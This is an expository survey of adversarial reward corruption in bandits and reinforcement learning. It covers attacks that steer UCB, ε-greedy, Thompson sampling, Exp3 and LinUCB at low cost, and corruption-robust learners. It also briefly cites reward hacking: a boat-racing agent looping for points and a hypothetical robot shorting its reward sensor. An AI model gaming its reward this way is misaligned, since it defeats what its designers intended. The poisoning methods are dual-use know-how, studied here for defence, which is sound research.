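# Adversarial corruption of reward feedback in bandits and reinforcement learning: when an attacker can steer learning and when robustness is possible

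## How learners use rewards and how an attacker can change them

Reward corruption is the deliberate or accidental alteration of the feedback a learning algorithm uses to choose its actions. The algorithm takes an action, receives a number that rates the result, and gradually chooses actions with better numbers more often, so anyone who can change the numbers can influence its choices. The usual example is click fraud. An advertising platform picks an ad for each page view, earns money when the user clicks, and learns from the clicks which ads to show. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes a bot that repeatedly makes searches that bring up a particular ad and never clicks on it. This lowers the ad's measured click rate, and the platform shows a competitor's ad instead.

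Fake feedback of this sort is common. Twitch, a live-streaming site, favours streams with many viewers on its homepage. Digiday's *WTF is viewbotting?* describes streamers who pay for automated viewers, hoping to appear there. In June 2026 a song reached first place on Spotify's daily US chart after its streams rose by around 70% in a day. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 streams as fake, and the song dropped back to fourth, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit after suspicious Kalshi activity* (2026).

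A chart only counts, but a learner also acts on its counts, and its actions determine which data it gets next. Once a platform stops showing an ad, the ad can't collect the clicks it would need to recover. However, a learner that keeps checking its less favoured options may gather enough honest data to outweigh the fake data. This raises the questions of how much an attacker must alter to make a learner settle on the attacker's choice, and whether there are problems in which no small amount is enough.

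Two papers began the study of this subject in 2018. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues built attacks on standard learners, while Lykouris and colleagues built a learner that tolerates some corruption. Both papers started from the same simple model of learning.

### Bandits, regret and optimism

A multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines, has K arms and runs for T rounds. In each round the learner picks one arm and receives a random reward from that arm's fixed but unknown distribution. The learner does not see the rewards the other arms would have given. For the advertising platform, each ad is an arm, a click gives a reward of 1, no click gives a reward of 0, and an arm's mean reward is its click rate.

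The usual yardstick, as Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets it out, is the reward from always playing the best arm. Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a, μ* for the largest of these means, and aₜ for the arm that the learner plays in round t. The regret after T rounds is

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

Regret is calculated from clean rewards, the rewards the environment produced before anyone altered them. A learner is no-regret if its regret over T rounds grows more slowly than T, written R(T) = o(T), in every environment of the kind under study. Its average regret per round then shrinks to zero, although its total regret may keep growing.

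A learner that always plays the arm with the best average so far can stop playing a good arm after a few unlucky rounds. UCB1 (upper confidence bound) guards against this by adding a confidence radius to each arm's average to account for uncertainty. After n pulls of an arm, the radius is √(2 ln T / n). The learner plays the arm with the highest sum, called the index.

Suppose the learner chooses between two ads over T = 10,000 rounds. It has shown ad A 400 times with an average reward of 0.60, and ad B 100 times with an average of 0.45. A's radius is 0.21, so its index is 0.81. B's radius is 0.43, because the learner has shown it less often, so its index is 0.88. The learner therefore shows B, the ad with the lower average. B's radius shrinks each time the learner shows it. If B's average stays at 0.45, its index falls below A's once it has been shown 139 times in total, and the learner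 goes back to A.

This rule has no regret because it limits how often the learner plays an inferior arm. With high probability, every average lies within its radius of the true mean. When this holds and the learner plays an inferior arm a with radius r, that arm's index is at most μ(a) + 2r. It is also at least as high as the best arm's index, which is at least μ*. The gap Δ = μ* − μ(a) is therefore at most 2r, and solving for n gives n ≤ 8 ln T / Δ². If the true click rates are 0.60 and 0.45, the learner shows B at most about 3,300 times in 10,000 rounds and at most about 4,900 times in a million. Slivkins uses this argument to derive regret of order log T for fixed gaps and of order √(KT log T) for any gaps.

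The same calculation suggests why a good learner is vulnerable. It collects little data on arms it estimates to be inferior, so an attacker can shift the averages for those arms with only a small total change to the rewards.

### Linear bandits and LinUCB

In a linear bandit, the mean rewards of all the arms depend on a single unknown parameter vector θ*, whereas in an ordinary bandit they are unrelated. Each arm a has a known feature vector xₐ with d entries, and its mean reward is the inner product xₐ·θ*, so the learner has only d numbers to estimate, however many arms there are.

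LinUCB, the standard learner for this setting, has an estimate, a width and a choice rule. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, state it as follows. The estimate comes from ridge regression, which picks the vector θ that minimises the sum of squared prediction errors plus a penalty λ‖θ‖² on its length. The solution after t rounds is

θ̂ₜ = Aₜ⁻¹ (x₁r₁ + … + xₜrₜ), with Aₜ = λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₜxₜᵀ,

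where xᵢ is the feature vector of the arm that the learner played in round i and rᵢ is the reward it received. The width for arm a is αₜ√(xₐᵀAₜ⁻¹xₐ). It is small for arms that point in a direction about which the learner has much data, and the factor αₜ makes it large enough to cover the estimation error with high probability. The learner then plays the arm with the largest value of xₐ·θ̂ₜ plus width. Its regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

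This is the same idea as UCB1's. If each arm's feature vector has a 1 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere, the width for an arm with n pulls becomes αₜ/√(n + λ). *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) covers both learners with one condition, that with high probability every estimate stays within its confidence radius of the true mean.

For an attacker, though, the two settings differ greatly. Suppose arm 1 has features (1, 0), arm 2 has features (0.6, 0.8), and λ = 1. The learner has played arm 1 nine times, with an average reward of 0.8, and has never played arm 2. Ridge regression gives θ̂ = (0.72, 0), so the learner estimates a reward of 0.72 for arm 1 and 0.6 × 0.72 ≈ 0.43 for arm 2. If an attacker cuts arm 1's nine rewards to an average of 0.3, θ̂ becomes (0.27, 0) and the estimates fall to 0.27 and 0.16. The attacker has lowered the estimate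 for arm 2 without changing any rewards from arm 2. If arm 2's features were (0, 1) instead, its estimate would be zero both before and after the attack.

The spillover can hinder the attacker. An attacker who lowers arm 1's rewards to promote arm 2 also lowers the learner's estimate of arm 2, at least until the learner has tried arm 2. With more arms, the estimates can be so closely linked that the attacker cannot promote some targets at all. The attack margin measures how much freedom the attacker still has to promote a target.

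The name LinUCB covers algorithms that differ in whether the arms share parameters. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced the original, which chose news stories for Yahoo's front page using features of the user and the article. On a record of more than 33 million events, it earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit learner that ignored those features. In its simplest version, each article has its own parameter vector, so false clicks on one article do not affect the estimates for the others. False clicks spill over only when the arms share a parameter vector, as in the linear bandit of Wang and colleagues.

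### Decisions over several steps

A bandit learner faces the same choice in every round, whereas in a Markov decision process (MDP) its action also affects its next state. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses the finite-horizon version, in which the learner plays episodes of H steps. At step h, the learner observes a state s, takes an action a, collects a reward rₕ(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability Pₕ(s′ | s, a).

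A policy π assigns an action to every state and step. Its Q-function, Qₕ(s, a), is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s at step h and following π for the rest of the episode. A learner that knew the best policy's Q-function could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q in each state. Regret is the sum, over T episodes, of the difference between the expected reward of the best policy and that of the policy the learner followed, where T now counts episodes. The occupancy of a state under π at step h is the probability that π reaches the state at that step.

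A linear MDP has a known feature vector φ(s, a) with d entries for each state and action, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in it:

rₕ(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θₕ and Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·mₕ(s′),

with θₕ and mₕ unknown. The Q-function of every policy is then linear in φ too. The expected reward from the next step onwards is an average over next states, weighted by Pₕ, and each of those weights is linear in φ. This lets the learner of Jin and colleagues, LSVI-UCB, run something close to LinUCB at each step. It works backwards from the end of the episode and fits by ridge regression the sum of the observed reward and the highest estimated Q at the next state. Then it adds a confidence width and acts on the result. Over N steps in total its regret is of order √(d³H³N), up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the number of states.

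A false reward affects more of the learner's estimates here than in a bandit. If an attacker alters the reward at the last step, the estimated Q at that step changes. The regression for the previous step uses that estimate, so its result changes too, and so on back to the start of the episode.

Linear MDPs include several simpler models as special cases. If every pair of state and action has its own coordinate in φ, the linear MDP is a tabular MDP, which has finitely many states and actions with no shared structure. With H = 1 and a single state, it is a linear bandit, and if each action also has its own coordinate, it is an ordinary multi-armed bandit. A theorem that holds for all linear MDPs therefore applies to each of these models.

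### What the attacker does, and what it costs

Jun and colleagues place the attacker between the environment and the learner. Each round of a bandit runs as follows:

1. The learner picks an arm aₜ.
2. The environment produces the clean reward rₜ.
3. The attacker sees both, and chooses an alteration cₜ, which may be zero.
4. The learner receives rₜ + cₜ and updates its estimates, unaware of the attacker.

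In an MDP, the attacker does the same at every step of every episode, without altering the states or transitions. Jun and colleagues had large recommendation systems in mind, where one module selects an item, another collects the click, and a third updates the policy. An intruder at the point where the system matches clicks to items would see exactly the information needed for step 3.

The attack cost is the sum of the absolute alterations, |c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_T|. In the example of ads A and B, suppose the attacker has turned 80 of A's 240 clicks into non-clicks, at an attack cost of 80. A's average is then 0.40 instead of 0.60, and its index is 0.61. The learner now stays with B until about B's 680th pull, instead of leaving at the 139th. It then returns to A, and unaltered rewards begin to raise A's average back toward 0.60. A single burst of alterations only delays this return, so the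 attacker has to keep altering rewards to keep the learner on B. The question is how fast the attack cost then grows.

In the theory, an attack is small if its total change to the rewards is o(T), so that the average change per round tends to zero, and successful if the learner plays the target arm in all but o(T) rounds. The most obvious attack, raising the target's own reward, cannot be both. To make B look better than A, the attacker must add more than 0.15 every time the learner plays B, which in a successful attack is nearly every round. The total change is about 1,500 over 10,000 rounds and about 150,000 over a million. Jun and colleagues point out that this total grows linearly with T. A small, successful attack has to leave the target's reward nearly unchanged and lower the rewards of the other arms, which the attacker alters only when the learner plays them.

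The literature considers two goals for an attacker. One is to install a target, and the other is to cause regret, no matter which bad arms the learner ends up playing. Lykouris and colleagues designed their learner to withstand the second. An attacker who installs an inferior target also causes regret, because a learner that plays an arm with gap Δ in almost every one of T rounds has regret of almost ΔT. So a learner whose regret stays sublinear under a given amount of corruption cannot have adopted an inferior target under that amount. But a learner can have high regret without adopting the attacker's target. Researchers now study, as a separate question, how small the regret can be for a given corruption budget C, which is an upper limit on the total corruption.

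### Strong and weak corruption

The attacker in the protocol above moves after seeing the learner's action. The adversary of Lykouris and colleagues moves earlier. In their model the learner first settles on a probability for each arm. The environment then draws a reward for every arm, and the adversary, who knows the probabilities but not which arm will come up, may alter all of these rewards. Only then does the learner draw its arm. The corruption in a round is the largest alteration to any arm, whether or not the learner plays that arm, and the budget C caps the sum over rounds. (They also compute regret on the altered rewards, which changes it by at most 2C.)

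Under strong corruption, the attacker sees the learner's action before choosing how to alter the reward, while under weak corruption the attacker fixes an alteration for every possible action beforehand. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, show that this difference in timing is equivalent to a difference in how corruption is measured. An attacker who waits to see the action could get the same result by planning an alteration for each possible action in advance and applying the one that matches. The strong measure counts only the alteration to the action the learner took, whereas the weak measure counts the largest alteration in the plan.

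The two measures can give very different totals for the same false rewards. Suppose a learner randomises and plays ad A with probability 1% in each of 10,000 rounds, and the attacker plans to lower A's reward by 0.3 whenever A is played. The expected total is 30 under the strong measure. Under the weak measure it is 3,000, because the plan contains an alteration of 0.3 in every round.

This example works only if the learner randomises. UCB1 and LinUCB are deterministic given the past rewards and the tie-breaking rule, so an attacker who knows the algorithm can predict the next arm and plan to alter only that arm's reward. The two measures are then equal. To interpret a guarantee against corruption of size C, a reader therefore needs to know which measure C refers to and whether the learner randomises. Papers on attacks mostly assume the strong attacker, while many early papers on robust learners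 assume the weak one.

### When an environment is attackable

Wang and colleagues define vulnerability as a property of the environment and the target together, rather than of the learner. A linear bandit is attackable with respect to a target arm if, for every no-regret learner, there is an attack that changes the rewards by o(T) in total and makes the learner play the target in at least T − o(T) rounds, with high probability and for all sufficiently large T.

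The restriction to no-regret learners matters because it excludes algorithms that ignore their rewards, such as one that always plays arm 1. An attacker cannot steer such an algorithm, but it does not learn either. The order of the quantifiers matters more, because "for every learner" comes first and the attack may therefore depend on the learner. The definition also requires only that a suitable attack exist, not that an attacker who does not know θ* be able to find it.

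By this definition, an environment is not attackable, or is intrinsically robust for a given target, if some no-regret learner withstands every attack of cost o(T). Other no-regret learners may still fail there. For example, suppose a learner runs LinUCB unless its first ten rewards all equal exactly 0.123, in which case it plays arm 1 forever. If the rewards carry continuous noise, unaltered rewards will essentially never match this pattern, so the learner is still no-regret. But in any environment where arm 1 is the target, an attacker can make the learner play it forever by altering the first ten rewards.

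In the proof by Wang and colleagues, the learner that resists attack is plain LinUCB, which has no built-in defence against corruption. Intrinsic robustness is of practical interest because it does not require an unusual learner. Anyone who runs a different algorithm in an intrinsically robust environment still needs a separate argument that the algorithm resists attack.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to linear MDPs, replacing the target arm with a target policy and rounds with episodes. The definition requires that, for every no-regret learner, some attack of total cost o(T) makes the learner follow the target policy in at least T − o(T) episodes, at every state and step that the policy reaches with positive probability. States that the target policy never reaches are excluded because a learner following that policy never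 reaches them either.

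## 2018 to 2020: Standard multi-armed bandit learners can be steered cheaply

In an ordinary multi-armed bandit, an attacker can choose any arm as the target and steer any no-regret learner toward it. The proof is short if the attacker knows every arm's mean reward, so Jun and colleagues start with that case, which they call the oracle attack. The attacker changes the reward only when the learner plays an arm other than the target. It then subtracts that arm's lead over the target in mean reward plus a fixed margin m, or nothing if the arm is already worse than the target by m or more.

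### Why low regret makes an attack cheap

The argument has three steps:

1. The attack makes the target the best arm in the altered rewards. The learner receives rewards with fixed means, in which the target leads every other arm by at least m. It has no way to tell this from an honest bandit with the same means.
2. The attacker never alters the target's own reward, so a round in which the learner plays the target costs nothing.
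3. The no-regret property limits how often the attacker must pay. Measured on the altered means, each play of another arm adds at least m to the learner's regret. If that regret is at most R(T), the learner plays other arms at most R(T)/m times.

Write D for the lead of the truly best arm over the target. No single alteration exceeds D + m, so

attack cost ≤ (D + m) · R(T) / m.

With D and m fixed, the amount of corruption the attacker needs grows no faster than the learner's regret bound. For a learner with regret of order log T, such as UCB1, that amount is also of order log T. The learner has low regret on the corrupted rewards, but on the clean rewards it loses D in almost every round.

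Suppose ads A, B and C earn 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 per view on average, and the attacker wants a UCB1 learner to show C for a million rounds. The attacker subtracts 0.50 from every reward from A and 0.30 from every reward from B. Both now appear to average 0.40, which is 0.10 below C. With Δ = 0.10, the earlier bound of 8 ln T / Δ² plays for an inferior arm limits A and B to about 11,050 plays each. The attacker therefore subtracts at most about 8,840 in total, less than 0.01 per round, and the learner shows C at least 97.7% of the time. Over ten million rounds, the limit on the total subtracted rises only to about 10,300.

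A bigger margin makes each alteration dearer but the whole attack cheaper:

| C's lead in the altered rewards | Taken off A and off B | Plays of A and B together, at most | Attack cost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 and 0.30 | 22,100 | 8,840 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 and 0.60 | 1,380 | 970 |
| 1.00 | 1.40 and 1.20 | 220 | 290 |

Each alteration equals the arm's lead plus the margin. Multiplying the margin by ten therefore makes each alteration less than ten times as large, but divides the limit on the number of plays by a hundred.

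### Attackers who do not know the mean rewards

A real attacker would rarely know the arms' mean rewards. Subtracting the same guessed amount from every rival arm's rewards works only if the guess is larger than the most by which any rival's mean exceeds the target's. Otherwise, some rival still looks better than the target, and the learner settles on it. For ε-greedy and a version of UCB, Jun and colleagues therefore designed attacks that calculate each change from the rewards observed so far.

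In most rounds ε-greedy plays the arm with the best average so far, and otherwise it explores by picking an arm at random. The attack acts after each play of a rival arm. It lowers the reward by the smallest amount that gives

(altered average of the rival) ≤ (average of the target) − 2β(N).

Here N is the number of times the learner has played the target, and β(N) = √((2σ²/N) · log(π²KN²/3δ)) is a confidence radius, where σ is the noise level and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The attacker needs a margin of two radii because the target's average may now be one radius above its true mean and later fall to one radius below it. With this margin, the target keeps the highest average, and the learner plays it whenever it does not explore.

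In the usual schedule, the learner explores in round t with probability cK/t, for some constant c, and then picks one of the K arms uniformly at random. A rival arm therefore gets about c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T) plays, or roughly c ln T. On each of these plays, the attacker alters the reward by, on average, little more than the arm's lead, so the total corruption is of order log T.

Steering UCB requires larger changes to the rewards. An arm's bonus in round t, 3σ√(log t / n) after n plays, grows while the arm goes unplayed, so UCB soon plays an arm again if its average is only slightly lower. The attacker therefore keeps each rival arm's average lower by a further Δ₀. UCB can then return to a rival only while the bonus exceeds Δ₀, which requires n to be below 9σ² log t / Δ₀². The number of rounds in which the attacker must alter rewards is again logarithmic.

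In simulations with two arms, the attack made ε-greedy play the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. UCB played the worse arm in all but 2 of ten million rounds, compared with 156 without an attack. Most of the total change to UCB's rewards came near the start, when a few large alterations pushed the better arm's average so low that its exploration bonus took a very long time to make up the difference. These are toy problems with Gaussian noise whose level the attacker knows, but the results agree closely with the theory.

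### Attackers who do not know the learner

Both rules are tailored to a particular learner. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Shroff (2019) studied what an attacker can do without knowing which learner is in use. They also studied a learner that updates only occasionally, which is an easier target.

A news site might collect clicks all day and update its learner at night. An attacker with access to the log can then edit the whole day's rewards at once rather than round by round. Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, showed how to compute such an edit for learners that use features of the user. Liu and Shroff did the same for ordinary bandits. They looked for the edit with the smallest sum of squared changes that would make the learner pick the target arm next with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε-greedy and UCB, this is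 a quadratic program with linear constraints, which always has a solution and which standard software solves quickly. For Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each arm from that arm's current posterior distribution and plays the arm with the highest value, they replaced the exact constraint with a slightly stricter convex one.

They tested this on 1,000 random problems, each with five arms, 1,000 logged rounds and the worst arm as the target. Every attack succeeded. Measured by the square root of the summed squares, the changes were less than 10% of the original rewards for ε-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB. UCB probably needed the smallest changes because it plays the arm with the highest index. By the end of the log the indices are nearly equal, so a small increase is enough to put the target first.

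In Liu and Shroff's online attack, ACE (adaptive attack by constant estimation), the attacker sees each reward before altering it and so can track every arm's average unaltered reward. Whenever the learner plays an arm other than the target, the attacker reduces the reward by that arm's estimated lead over the target plus a confidence radius for each of the two arms. This rule does not depend on how the learner chooses arms. Liu and Shroff state that ACE can steer any learner with logarithmic regret while the total change to the rewards also grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. In their simulations, ACE required a slightly larger total change than the tailored attack on ε-greedy and a much larger one than the tailored attack on UCB.

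*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) pointed out a gap in the general claim. ACE's alterations change as the attacker's estimates improve, so the means of the altered rewards drift. A guarantee for a stochastic bandit covers only rewards with fixed means, so a learner with such a guarantee might behave quite differently under ACE. The oracle attack avoids this problem because it subtracts the same amount from a given arm's reward each time. Every multi-armed bandit is therefore attackable in the sense defined earlier, which requires only that a suitable attack exist. Whether an attacker who starts out ignorant can always find one is a harder question.

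### The least an attack can cost

Judging by the table above, the attacker should make the margin as large as possible. In a million-round run, UCB1's confidence radius after a single play is √(2 ln 10⁶), or about 5.3. If the attacker subtracts about 5.7 from the first reward from A and 5.5 from the first reward from B, neither index is likely to overtake C's again, and the total change to the rewards is about 11. Both this total and the radius grow as √(log T).

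Jun and colleagues had noticed that an attacker who knows T in advance can achieve this reduction, but left open whether one who does not know T could match it. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) showed that an attacker can nearly match it without knowing T. After a rival's n-th play, the attacker keeps its altered average below the target's by at least 3σeⁿ plus the usual two radii, so the required gap grows exponentially with n. UCB's bonus in round t never exceeds 3σ√(log t), so the learner stops playing the rival after about ½ log log t plays. For a million rounds that is two plays, and the learner never exceeded this in Zuo's simulations of that length. With a true gap of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, the attack's changes to rewards totaled 2.4 on average, against 129.4 for the earlier attack on UCB. A similar rule steers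 Thompson sampling, also with total changes of order √(log T).

No attack on UCB can succeed with much less corruption. To hold a rival arm to n plays, the attacker must lower its average reward by the gap Δ plus a term of order √(log T / n). Over n plays, the total corruption is nΔ plus a term of order √(n log T), and this total is smallest when n = 1. Zuo gives a precise version for two arms with Gaussian rewards. If the total corruption is less than Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1, then with probability 0.9 UCB plays the better arm in more than 1 round in 26.

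Against ε-greedy, the minimum total corruption is higher, of order log T, and the original attack by Jun and colleagues is already close to optimal. The minimum is higher because ε-greedy explores at random regardless of past rewards, so it keeps sampling the better arm and the attacker has to cancel the new evidence each time. With UCB, a single very low reward can keep the learner away from an arm for the rest of the run.

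In Zuo's proposed defence, the learner usually plays the arm with the best average but gives every other arm a small constant probability in every round. Each arm then collects a number of plays proportional to T, so a total corruption of o(T) barely moves its average. For any ε fixed in advance, the learner earns at least a share 1 − ε of the best possible clean reward, up to an o(T) term. But it keeps playing inferior arms at a constant rate, so its regret is linear even when nobody attacks. Because it is not a no-regret learner, its resistance does not contradict the three-step argument.

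The attacks that need the least corruption rely on rewards far outside the normal range, which many systems would reject. For an ad that normally earns between 0 and 1 per view, the attacker would have to report a reward of nearly −5. Later work covers attacks that stay within such limits.

### Learners built for adversarial rewards

Some learners do not assume that rewards have fixed means. They are designed for adversarial bandits, where losses between 0 and 1 can follow any sequence, and regret compares the learner's total loss with that of the best single arm in hindsight. Exp3, the classic learner for this setting, chooses its arms at random and has regret of order √T on every sequence fixed in advance. This guarantee alone does not show that Exp3 can withstand an attacker.

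The guarantee helps the attacker. In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023), the attacker reports a loss of 1 whenever the learner plays any arm other than the target, and leaves the target's losses unchanged. This is equivalent to running the learner on a different sequence of losses, in which the target is the best arm. The guarantee holds on that sequence too, so the learner must soon play mostly the target. The drift that was a problem for ACE is not a problem here, because the guarantee doesn't require fixed means.

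If the learner's regret is of order T^α and the target arm's loss always stays at least a constant ρ below 1, then the number of times the learner plays other arms and the total corruption are both at most of order T^α/ρ. A learner with a better regret guarantee can therefore be steered with less corruption. If the target's loss can reach 1, the attacker cannot make the other arms look worse and must lower the target's loss slightly, by an amount that shrinks over time. The total corruption is then of order T^((1+α)/2), or T^(3/4) for Exp3. Ma and Zhou also prove that an attacker who must succeed against every learner with regret of order T^α needs total corruption of at least order T^α on some problem. Their attack matches this lower bound in the first case but not in the second.

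In a test with T = one million rounds, the attacker's target arm had a constant loss of 0.5 and the only other arm had a loss of 0. Exp3 played the target 1.5% of the time without the attack and 98.5% of the time with it, and the attack changed the losses by an average of about 0.01 per round. The attack also worked on ExpRb, a version of Exp3 that tolerates total corruption up to a limit set in advance. With limits of T^0.5, T^0.7 and T^0.9, ExpRb played the target 98.3%, 89.7% and 63.2% of the time. The total corruption exceeded the limit in all three cases, so the results are consistent with ExpRb's guarantee. They also show that setting a higher limit makes the attack less effective and increases the corruption it requires.

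Even a regret guarantee that held under attack would not always prevent the learner from settling on the attacker's target arm. If two arms differ in loss by only 1/√T per round, a learner can play the worse one in all T rounds and still have regret of only √T. This can't happen in a stochastic bandit where the gap between arms stays fixed as T grows.

### Contextual bandits with separate parameters

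Garcelon and colleagues extended the argument to a setting closer to real recommendation systems. In each round the learner sees a context, which is a feature vector x describing the current user. Each arm a has its own unknown parameter vector θₐ and mean reward θₐ·x. The best arm can therefore differ from user to user, but the attacker wants the learner to show everyone the same one.

Their attack assumes that every mean reward is positive. Whenever the learner plays a rival arm, the attacker replaces the reward with zero-mean noise. This creates a linear contextual bandit in which every rival has θₐ = 0 and the target keeps its true parameters, so the target is best for every user. The altered problem is stationary, which fixes the weakness they had found in ACE, and the three steps hold for any no-regret learner with total corruption of o(T). For LinUCB, they also prove that the number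 of rival-arm plays grows at most as (log T)².

They tested four learners over a million rounds each. On synthetic problems, the learners chose the target in more than 97.8% of rounds on average. An adaptive attack modelled on ACE, for which they had no general proof, reached 99.4%. On joke ratings from Jester and film ratings from MovieLens, the averages stayed above 94%. The lowest single result was 77%, from a linear form of Thompson sampling.

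This attack is possible because each arm has a separate parameter vector. False rewards for one arm do not affect the estimates for the others, so the attacker can set every rival's apparent value to zero without lowering the target's, as in an ordinary bandit.

By 2020, attacks had succeeded against optimistic learners, randomised learners and learners that adapt to each user. Liu and Shroff concluded that no good stochastic bandit learner could withstand online poisoning. The corruption-tolerant learner of Lykouris and colleagues did not contradict this, because its guarantee covered only weak corruption. Under strong corruption, every environment seemed vulnerable. Nobody had yet tried the attack on a linear bandit whose arms share one parameter vector.

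## 2017 to 2022: The first learners with guarantees under corruption

Work on defences began with a problem that involved no attacker. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked what a learner can do when some of its rewards are wrong. In one real example, a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored well but lost every race. They also imagined a cleaning robot discovering that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading.

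### Rewards that are wrong in certain states

In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the learner observes there. Regret is calculated from the true reward alone. The corruption function never changes, so the robot gets the same false reading each time it returns to the shower.

If the corruption function can be anything, no learner can do well. Suppose every reading is correct in one world, while in another the true reward of each state is 1 minus the reading. The learner observes the same rewards in both, so it behaves the same way. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this pairing to prove that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

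They then restrict the corruption by assuming that the designers can vouch for some safe states and that at most q of the remaining states are corrupt. Even then, with q = 2, there are environments with n doubtful states in which an ordinary reward-maximising learner has a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.9 out of a possible 1 when n is ten. These environments are otherwise easy, since the learner can move freely between the doubtful states and most of them have decent rewards. A Bayesian learner that treats the readings only as evidence about the true reward does no better. No number of further visits would reveal whether the state with the most promising reading is in fact the worst, or the one with the lowest reading the best.

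Learning becomes possible again if the learner can get information about a state's reward while in another state. The smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the learner knows that at most one of them is corrupt. Suppose first that the learner can observe only the reward of the state it is in, and that it observes 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The true rewards may be (0, 1) with no corruption, (0, 0) with state 2 corrupt, or (1, 1) with state 1 corrupt. Only (1, 0) is ruled out, because both states would have to be corrupt.

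Suppose that in each state the learner receives reports about the rewards of both states, and that a corrupt state can falsify any report received there. The learner receives the reports (0, 1) in both states. If the true rewards were anything else, it would have received a false report in both states, but at most one state can be corrupt, so the true rewards are (0, 1).

Two viewpoints are enough here only because they agree. In general, Everitt and colleagues require that the learner can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. At most q of those states give wrong answers, so a majority vote is always right. The learner can then work out every true reward in finite expected time, and its average regret goes to zero. They suggest that careful human evaluations in the lab, or stories that describe many situations, could meet this requirement. However,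 the result assumes that errors depend on the state the learner is in, not the state it is asking about. An evaluator with a consistent bias about showers would give the same wrong answer from every room.

### Slow learners that correct fast ones

A bandit learner usually has no other source to check a reward against. An ad platform, for example, can observe ad A's click rate only by displaying ad A. The learner can only play the arm again, which helps only if the corruption runs out. Lykouris and colleagues therefore limited the total amount of corruption, C, and let the attacker choose where and when to use it.

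The starting point was active arm elimination, a close relative of UCB1. The learner plays the remaining arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another arm's. An attacker who corrupts roughly the first log T rewards can get the best arm dropped.

A learner that knows C can prevent this with wider intervals. Corruption of C in total shifts an average of n rewards by at most C/n, so adding C/n to each radius keeps the best arm in play. With probability 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

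Σ [log(KT/δ) + C] / Δ(a),

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. But the learner now needs many more plays before any interval is narrow enough to be useful, and its regret is proportional to C even when nobody attacks.

To avoid this loss, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of the learner, one fast and one slow. A random draw assigns each round to the slow copy with probability 1/C and to the fast copy otherwise, and each copy learns only from its own rounds. The attacker must choose the corruption before the draw and so cannot target the slow copy. On average, only about one of the C units of corruption reaches the slow copy, and a slightly wider confidence interval absorbs it. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too. If corruption has made the fast copy drop the best arm, the fast copy eventually runs out of arms, and the learner then plays one that the slow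 copy has kept.

For an unknown C, the learner runs about log T copies and assigns a round to copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). Whatever C turns out to be, some copy is slow enough to be almost free of corruption, and it overrules all the faster ones. The regret is at most of order

Σ [KC·log(KT/δ) + log T] · log(KT/δ) / Δ(a).

Corruption multiplies the regret here because the learner has to wait for the slow copy. If C is 1,000, that is the tenth copy, which gets one round in 1,024. If it needs 3,000 plays of each of two arms to tell them apart, that takes about six million rounds, and the faster copies may play the inferior arm during almost all of them.

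Some dependence on C is unavoidable. Lykouris and colleagues consider two arms, one of which always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and an attacker who makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess which arm is better during those rounds, so it loses C/2 in reward on average, even if it knows C.

### Making the cost of corruption additive

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, gave a regret bound in which corruption adds a term instead of multiplying the regret. Their learner, BARBAR ("bad arms get recourse"), never drops an arm, so one that looked bad still gets some plays and can recover. It divides the run into epochs whose minimum length grows fourfold each time. At the start of each epoch, it uses the previous epoch's rewards to estimate every arm's gap, then draws arms at random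 in proportions that give each about λ/(estimated gap)² plays.

To distort an epoch's estimates by a given amount, the attacker needs corruption proportional to the length of that epoch. The distortion also fades quickly. In the proof, its effect on the estimates shrinks by a factor of eight with each further epoch while the scale of the epochs grows by a factor of four, so the harm halves each time and the total stays proportional to the corruption. With probability 1 − δ, BARBAR's regret is at most of order

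KC + Σ (log T / Δ(a)) · log(K log T / δ).

The learner does not need to know C. On a hard problem with K arms and gaps of √(K/T), it tolerates corruption of order √(T/K) with essentially no increase in regret, whereas the earlier bound worsens even when C is a constant. But the constants are large. With two arms, a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the formula for λ gives about 10,600, so BARBAR plays both arms equally for its first 21,000 rounds.

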